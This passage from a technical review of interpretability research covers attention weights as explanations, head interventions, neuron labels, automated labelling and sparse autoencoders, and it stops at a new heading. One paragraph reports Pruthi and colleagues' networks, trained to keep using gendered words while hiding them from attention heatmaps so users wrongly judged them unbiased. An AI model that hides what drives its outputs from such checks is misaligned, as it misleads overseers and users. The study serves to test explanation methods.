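The first term is the distance between the two networks' outputs, the second is the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. On all four remaining datasets, the new networks classified about as well as the originals, although their attention weights differed by an average of at least 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's second prediction therefore fails under the stricter rules too, though less dramatically than when they searched separately for each text.

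Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the two kinds of weights were equally good. They built a simple network that processes each word without any context, gave it fixed attention weights from another source, and trained the rest of it. If an adversary's weights are a real alternative, they should serve this network as well as the original weights do. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb film reviews |
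|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original ones. The exception was Anemia, where Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. The original weights were also better guides than the ones the simple network learned itself.

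These results are good evidence that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. They show that the weights point to words that are useful for the task, but not that the original network based its answer on those words. A list of the words that doctors consider most relevant to diabetes might also guide the simple network very well, but it would reveal nothing about the recurrent one. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

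### Removing what gets the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, ignoring how the words had become those vectors. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they still summed to one. The networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

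In one set of networks, the last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the network's decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, though removing a random sentence changed it less often. The low figure is partly due to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to produce the same decision.

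A second test avoids that problem by removing vectors in ranked order until the decision changes. A good ranking should need few removals. Serrano and Smith compared a ranking by attention weights with one based on gradients. Sixteen of their networks had a first stage that mixes information between words. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In networks without a mixing stage, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. The mixing stage thus made attention a worse guide to the vectors that the attention layer receives, as well as to the original words.

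A later paper, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), found more support for attention. It grouped the vectors by rank, with the highest-weighted vector of every text in one group, the second-highest in the next, and so on, then estimated how much information each group carries about the network's output. In recurrent networks with the type of attention behind Jain and Wallace's main results, the groups with higher weights tended to carry more. When two weights were close, their order was unreliable. The study measured which information is present, averaged over many texts, so it supports a loose trust in attention but does not establish that the brightest word in a given review is the one the network used.

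### What the two sides mean by explanation

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the dispute and found that much of it is about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Jain and Wallace were testing faithfulness, that is, whether the weights show why the network made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some writers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation. By that definition, a second explanation does not count against the first, but testing plausibility requires asking people whether they find the account plausible, which neither paper did.

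Bibal and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which people judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to a prediction, and agreed with each other very closely. The survey also describes how such judgements can go wrong. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which gendered words such as pronouns helped to predict the answer, and added a penalty for attending to those words. The networks kept using the words, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted them, so users wrongly believed that the networks were unbiased. Because these networks were trained to mislead, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it does refute the general claim that a network ignores the words to which it gives little weight.

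Specifying the task resolves some of the disagreement. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the attention weights has little effect when a network classifies a single text, but substantially harms performance when the network has to relate two texts, as in translation. Most of Jain and Wallace's datasets involve classifying a single text.

Even the correlation test, which both sides had accepted, is open to question. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) compared several well-known explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them. If good methods often disagree, disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention. Neely and colleagues therefore reject agreement between methods as a criterion. The removal tests do not depend on such agreement, since they compare a ranking with the network's own behaviour.

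In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or not. This suits testing well because it calls for specific claims. "Attention explains this network" is too vague to test, but the next batch of reviews could disprove the claim that "in at least 80% of reviews, deleting the highest-weighted word changes the score more than deleting any other word".

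### Large weights on short vectors

Most of the 2019 experiments used networks with one or two attention layers. A transformer has many heads in every layer, and in each of them a large weight can come with a small contribution if the value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much difference this makes in practice. They rewrote a head's output at position $i$ as

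$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. What token $j$ contributes is the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, and its length is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

In BERT, a few special tokens combine large weights with short vectors. BERT's input contains a token that marks the start and others that separate passages, and earlier researchers had noticed that many heads put very large weights on the separators. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that separators, the start token and punctuation get a large share of the weight but contribute little. For separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

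This fits Clark and colleagues' (2019) proposal that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. They had also observed that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Someone who read the large weights in a heatmap as a sign of importance would have predicted a large effect.

For ordinary words the error is smaller. In an average head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varies by about 22% around its mean, so the weights give a rough idea of the contributions. Some heads vary much more, and in the most variable one the lengths ranged from about 1 to nearly 13. BERT also gives shorter vectors to frequent words, a pattern that does not show in the weights. In a separate experiment on German-to-English translation, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both measures with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. The lengths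 of the contributions matched those judgements more accurately than the weights did.

The first token of a text raises a related problem in the language models behind chatbots. No position in these models can draw on later ones, so the vector at the first position contains nothing about the rest of the text. If every prompt begins with the same marker, a head that puts nearly all its weight on that marker receives the same vector from it whatever the user wrote. The bright spot in the heatmap then mainly shows that the head is taking little from other positions.

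Vector lengths describe each token's contribution better than attention weights do, but they do not show its effect on the answer. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers do not use, or two long vectors may cancel each other out. A claim about which token determined the answer therefore still needs an intervention.

### Attention patterns as a source of hypotheses

A heatmap can also support a more modest claim about where a head attends. For example, Clark and colleagues reported BERT heads that link verbs to their direct objects. Researchers can test such a claim on new sentences with labelled direct objects, without changing the network. To find out whether the head matters for the model's output, they have to intervene on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the field's history as a shift from looking at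 heads to intervening on them.

Induction heads are the best-known example. Olsson and colleagues (2022) defined them as heads that, when a token occurs for the second time, attend to whatever followed it the first time. If a model relies on these heads to continue repeated sequences, removing them should damage that ability. Single-layer models should also lack them, because the mechanism needs heads in two successive layers. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by removing heads and by changing the architecture so that one layer could carry out the whole mechanism. The results in small models fitted the prediction. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and researchers have since run formal statistical tests on the circuit.

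Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, also began with a pattern, but they did not use it to choose which heads to study. They gave Llama-70B, a large open language model, a list of items and then asked it, for example, to find the fruit. Just before the model answered, certain heads in its middle layers put most of their attention weight on the fruit. Sharma and colleagues proposed that the query vector of such a head contains the criterion ("is this a fruit?") and that the head attends to any item that meets it.

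If so, copying the query vector into another prompt should carry the criterion with it. They took the query vectors from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. An algorithm searched all the model's heads for a small set whose swapped queries most favoured the fruit in the new list. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. With these heads' queries swapped, the model preferred the fruit to every other item in 86.3% of new cases. Swapping the queries of 79 random heads or 79 induction heads never had this effect.

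The selected heads' combined attention pattern matched the one that had prompted the study. This match was likely, because a query vector can influence the model only through the head's attention weights, so a search for effective queries would tend to find heads that move their attention to the right item. A stricter test of the mechanism swapped the key vectors of the fruit and an unrelated item. If the heads find items by their keys, the model should then choose the unrelated item, and it did in 432 of 552 cases.

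Sharma and colleagues also switched the heads off by forcing them to take information only from the first token. They used prompts that the model normally answers correctly, so accuracy began at 100%.

| Task | Accuracy without the filter heads | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select it from multiple-choice options | 0.4% | 100% |
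| Select the first matching item | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Count the matching items | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The last two rows and the tests with other criteria limit the hypothesis. Heads that the algorithm found using object categories also worked for people's professions (83.6%), but hardly ever for rhyming words (4.1%). When the question came before the list, swapping the queries had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that in this case the model marks each item as a match or not while reading it. To test this, they copied a match mark onto a wrong item, and the model chose that item. The original heatmap showed none of these limits.

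Studying individual heads like this takes a lot of work. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used a second network to sort the patterns. They treated the attention weights of code-writing models with 3 to 15 billion parameters as images, grouped similar images for each head, and used the groups to predict whether the model would complete Java code correctly. Their predictions were 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task, on a sample in which half of the completions were correct. Some patterns seem to reflect real processing, because certain square shapes disappeared when the input was random tokens, though Katzy and colleagues judged this by eye.

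They then disabled the heads that had been most useful for the prediction. On the best task, predicting the end of a line, this produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts. Disabling more of these heads made the model collapse, while disabling random heads caused only a gradual decline. The patterns thus identified heads that matter, which is a useful result for a method that takes little compute, but they were a poor guide to what those heads do. Disabling a few heads helped and disabling many was disastrous, whether the heads were associated with correct answers or with errors. If the patterns had been a good guide, disabling the first kind should have hurt and disabling the second should have helped. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete inside the model, but they leave this idea for others to test.

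### A network that hardly attends to its most influential input

Attention can give an accurate general picture with inaccurate details, as in some small transformers trained on a number theory problem. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation. Its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to tell rank 0 from rank 1. The input for each curve was a sequence of numbers called traces, one for each whole number from 1 to 128. The transformers classified about 99% of curves correctly.

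The traces at prime numbers determine all the others, so a mathematician might predict that the networks would attend more to the primes. In all 50 networks that Konda trained, the first layer gave prime positions 2 to 50 times as much attention on average as other positions.

To find which primes mattered most, Konda used activation patching on one representative network, swapping activations between curves of different rank one position at a time. The effect of each swap is the fraction of the difference between the two curves' outputs that it closes.

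| Position | Attention weight in one first-layer head | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The most influential position, 31, got almost no attention from this head. Position 11 got the most attention but was not among the ten most influential positions, three of which were not primes. Konda cites this mismatch as an example of Jain and Wallace's finding.

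The comparison has some weaknesses. The weights come from one of the four heads in the first layer, and no single swap had a large effect. Patching one position can also miss part of its influence. For example, the trace at 11 helps determine the traces at 22, 33 and other multiples of 11, which the swap leaves unchanged.

Konda's account of the algorithm came from the neurons instead. The most informative neuron weighted the primes almost exactly as the Mestre–Nagao sum does, a formula number theorists use to estimate the rank (rank correlation 0.997). The formula multiplies the trace at each prime $p$ by a number proportional to $\log(p)/p$, which gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. On this point the formula is closer to the attention weights than to the patching results, so neither attention nor patching should be treated as conclusive about which inputs matter.

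### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced a control for image saliency maps that compares a trained network's maps with those produced when the network's weights are random. Some maps barely change, as Leavitt and Morcos noted. Such maps cannot be showing what the network learned, however neatly they outline the object. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps can be insensitive to the labels on which the network trained.

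The test can refute a method but gives little support to one that passes, because a map that highlights the wrong parts of the image would pass as long as it changes with the weights. Later researchers have therefore added tests that remove the highlighted parts. Hooker and colleagues, for example, removed them from the training images and retrained the network, and found that several saliency methods did little better than a random choice of pixels.

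Without retraining, the result depends on how one removes part of an image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classifies breast scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan in a saliency map's order of importance and tracked the network's confidence. With a better map, confidence should fall sooner, which gives a lower score. In one version they painted the patches black, and in another they left the image unchanged but prevented the network from attending to the patches.

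| Order of removal | Score with black patches | Score with attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, even the best maps were barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention blocked, all three methods clearly beat the random order. The likely reason is that black patches make a scan look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence drops wherever they are placed. The same map of the same network can therefore pass or fail a test of whether it identifies the important regions, depending on what the test assumes about how to remove them.

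Poolpol and colleagues also tested plain attention weights from the last layer. With attention blocked, these scored 0.407, well ahead of the random order but behind the two best gradient methods. Part of the gap arises because attention weights are the same for every diagnosis, while gradients can be specific to one. Averaging the gradient maps over all three diagnoses removed most of their advantage. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network.

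## Descriptions of neurons and features

A label such as "responds to dogs" describes how a component behaves on every input, including inputs nobody has tried yet. Researchers therefore have many more chances to prove it wrong than they do with a heatmap, which concerns one input at a time.

### How a component gets a label

To label a component, researchers usually run many texts or images through the network, find the ten or twenty that activate the component most, and describe what these have in common. For image networks, they can also synthesise an input by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. The procedure needs only one activation value per input, so it works for neurons, features and any other direction in a network's activations.

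People read a label such as "dogs" as a claim about a component's inputs, its outputs, or both. The input claim is that the component activates on dogs and not on other things, and researchers can test it on new inputs without changing the network. The output claim is that the component makes the network more likely to answer "dog". To test that, researchers have to change the component's activation and see how this affects the answer.

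*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that needs one label for what activates it and another for its effect on the output. The feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would have missed the connection to war.

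### Early tests with single neurons

Some of the first tests of output claims used image classifiers, in which many neurons seem to respond to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a neuron prefers its favourite class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

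Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. One that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

If selective neurons contribute most to a network's performance, removing them should harm the network more than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with the harm caused by removing it. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship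 in later layers.

These results count against the idea that selective neurons matter more to the network as a whole, but they are a poor test of any particular label. Removing a neuron that detects dogs should make the network worse at recognising dogs, but it may hardly change overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit barely affected overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on some classes. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred, so predictions based on the unit's label were sometimes wrong.

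The best-known labelled neuron in a language model is the sentiment neuron. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a recurrent network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and reports that one neuron contained almost all the information about whether a review was positive. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained simple classifiers on the network's final activations, with and without that neuron. The table shows the percentage of texts the classifiers labelled correctly in two collections of film reviews.

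| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 91.46 |

The sentiment neuron is very informative, but the classifier does not need it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of them did better on SST than the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment is therefore spread across the network.

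This experiment does not test the output claim, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and did not change the language model. OpenAI had also fixed the neuron's value while the model generated text, which made the text more positive or more negative. That result can be true even if many other neurons carry the same information.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective neurons by penalising or rewarding selectivity during training. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. On a harder set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%, while increasing selectivity always lowered it. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved from single neurons into combinations of neurons. *On the special role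 of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests, however, that selectivity matters early in training.

Training a network against selectivity shows whether it can perform well without selective neurons, but not whether an ordinary network uses them. A dog neuron may well help a normally trained network recognise dogs, even if another network can recognise them without one.

### The same neuron on different datasets

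Claims about which inputs activate a neuron can also fail. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. (By "neuron" they mean an entry in the vector that BERT produces at the start token.) The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these collections would have suggested a convincing label, but that label would not have fit the other two.

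Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were those that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Across four datasets, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested 33 random directions in BERT's activations, and both annotators found patterns for 27 of them (82%). A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role, since almost any direction shows one. The likely reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction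 differ between datasets. Some directions did show consistent trends in word use, so the illusion need not affect every label. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend experiments on several datasets to find out which labels are reliable.

### Automated labels and simulation scores

Large models have far too many neurons for people to label and check by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both jobs. They studied GPT-2 XL, an early language model, with the help of the much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

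1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and have it write a short label.
3. Give the label to a simulator, which is another copy of GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the label's score.

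The simulator makes the label testable, because the label now leads to a definite prediction for every token. If $a_i$ is the actual activation on token $i$, $p_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron activates on "stop", but only after "don't". (Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron.) A broad label for it would be "the word 'stop'", and a narrow one would be "'stop' after 'don't'".

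| Token | Actual activation | Prediction from the broad label | Prediction from the narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop now" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "please don't stop" | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| "quit" in "don't quit" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "river" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "the bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "stop" in "stop the car" | 0 | 10 | 0 |

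The two labels give identical predictions on the first six tokens, so both score $100/\sqrt{80 \times 133.3} \approx 0.97$. When the last two tokens are included, the broad label's score falls to $70/\sqrt{93.5 \times 200} \approx 0.51$, while the narrow label's stays at 0.97. The score can therefore show that a label is too broad, but only if the evaluation texts contain cases such as "bus stop".

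Most labels scored badly. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons and that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. Scores also tended to be lower in later layers and in larger models. The low scores are disappointing for anyone who wants to understand GPT-2, but they show that the labels could fail the test.

Bills and colleagues also devised a score that involves the model's output. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, then do the same with the neuron's average activation. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ and $D_{\text{mean}}$ are the two average changes, the score is

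$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the simulated activations move the probabilities by 0.02 and the average activation moves them by 0.08, the score is 0.75. This score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation.

Even this score does not test claims about how a neuron affects the model's output. A perfect simulation would score 1 whatever the neuron's effect, and the label need not mention any effect. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences.

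### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels more strictly, using 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and placed them in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and checked whether these fit the label.

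The neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). When Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random, the labels scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the original labels contain some information about their neurons. But their errors don't seem to be borderline cases. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not in a sentence about Thursday.

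Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can get a high simulation score. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

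Other scoring methods have similar flaws. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and test labels for it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Researchers often check a label by showing people the top-activating pictures and asking whether the label fits. "Animal" is too broad, but it passes this check perfectly because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. If researchers instead check only whether the neuron activates on pictures that fit the label, "dog" passes perfectly, even though the neuron also activates on the cat.

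Oikarinen and colleagues used this to test the scores themselves. They took a correct label, randomly removed half of the examples counted as fitting it or added extra ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only 5 of 18 scoring methods passed both tests. Correlation passed both, except when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had done.

Huang and colleagues also tested the output claim. If a group of neurons represents years, then copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. Each time, they swapped the activations of the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for the concept, then compared the effect with swapping those of the same number of random neurons.

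Except on numbers, the labelled neurons had no more effect than the random ones. A third group, neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test prompts and inactive on others, had a much larger effect on every task. Activations can therefore help researchers find neurons that affect the model's behaviour, but the labels lost much of this information. Even these neurons had an effect only in large groups, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer. Such tasks may still exist, and each failed test is only modest evidence against a label.

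Some labels are too vague for any of these tests to give a clear result. More than 30% of the labels GPT-4 wrote include the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. They suggest that a programming language might work better than English for explanations.

### Labels that predict effects on the output

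Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored the two claims separately. For the input claim, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. This is a low bar, since a meaningless label could pass nearly half the time by chance.

To test the output claim, they amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same with two random features, and a judge, also a language model, tries to pick the set of texts that matches the label. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

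They compared labels from three sources: the usual top-activating inputs, the tokens that the feature's direction favours when multiplied by the model's final matrix, and the tokens whose logits change most when they amplify the feature. In four language models, labels from inputs did better on the input test, and labels from the two token lists did better on the output test. The largest gaps were between 15 and 30 percentage points. Labels that drew on all three sources generally did best on both tests.

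The output labels also led to some new predictions. An SAE usually contains "dead" features, which never seem to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels of such features to predict which inputs would activate them, and found inputs that did. Nobody had seen these features activate before, so the labels could not have been mere summaries of known activating inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

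Part of the trouble may be that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could label well, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Because they selected these directions for their scores, the increase does not show that the model uses them.

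A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without using any labels. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and these columns are the dictionary of features. The number $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. In the standard version, training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make the following quantity small:

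$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing $h$, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features. According to Barez and colleagues, $k$ is usually between 32 and 150, while the dictionary may have tens of thousands of features.

Researchers then label the features the same way they label neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that one public collection of SAEs, for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, would need tens of millions of labels. The research group EleutherAI estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model and around $200,000 with earlier methods.

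SAE features often seem easier to interpret than neurons, but their labels can fail in different ways. In absorption, for example, a feature may activate on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Someone using the first feature to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without any warning. Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the feature with a probe trained for the same property.

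### Are they the model's own features?

Papers on SAEs often describe the features an SAE finds as the features of the model, as if the model already contained a list of them. This is a stronger claim than any label, and it has testable consequences. For example, a second SAE trained on the same model should find the same features.

Most of an SAE's features usually do not reappear when it is retrained from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data and changed only the starting point. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features reappeared in another run. Barez and colleagues put the usual figure at under 50%. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare and context-specific ones often do not.

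A larger dictionary should contain the features of a smaller one, plus perhaps some rarer ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving features from large SAEs into small ones. Some could replace a similar feature in the small SAE. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the small SAE had been missing something. Leask and colleagues also trained a further SAE on the dictionary directions of an existing one, and many features split into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both results count against treating the dictionary as a list of basic units, since such a list should be complete and its entries should not split so easily.

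For example, suppose that a network represents "red" by the direction (1, 0) and "square" by the direction (0, 1), and that a red square produces the activation (3, 3). An SAE can rebuild this vector from "red" and "square" with two activations of 3, which total 6. It can also learn a single "red square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which needs only one activation of about 4.24. If red squares are common, the penalty favours the combined feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. Barez and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability. When features overlap, several sparse combinations can produce the same activations, and a good reconstruction does not show which one is right.

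The features an SAE learns also depend on the text it is trained on. Lee and colleagues cite a case study by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on different data from the same model. With chat data, they found a feature connected to the model's refusal of harmful requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A safety team that had trained its SAE on web text might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

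Finally, amplifying a feature should have the effect we would predict from its label. Lee and colleagues report that the effect often varies widely between inputs. On some inputs nothing happens, and on others the model changes in unintended ways. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks for a feature that supposedly represents a concept: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Failing the first check isn't conclusive, since another feature may carry the same information.

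### Random networks and random dictionaries

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps of trained and random networks, and the same control can be applied to features. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and labelled the features automatically. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

The labels from the random networks may have been correct. Even a random transformer passes on information about which token it has received, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on the word "nature". But a good label does not show that the network learned the feature. As with the probe on the untrained BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, a feature is evidence about training only if it clearly differs from what the same method finds in random networks.

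A second control keeps the trained language model and makes the SAE partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the dictionary directions or the weights that compute the feature activations to random values, froze them, and trained the rest. These SAEs were only 3% to 8% behind fully trained ones when the researchers used the five most informative features to predict a property of the text. They were also only modestly worse when the researchers ran the language model on the SAE's reconstruction of the language model's activations. On this second test, SAEs whose dictionary directions could move slightly from their random starting points closely matched fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

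These results show that a nearly random dictionary can score almost as well as a learned one on the usual metrics, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. They do not show that fully trained SAEs find nothing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point about training data, concluding that SAEs can behave similarly without having reproducible features.

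### The case for SAEs

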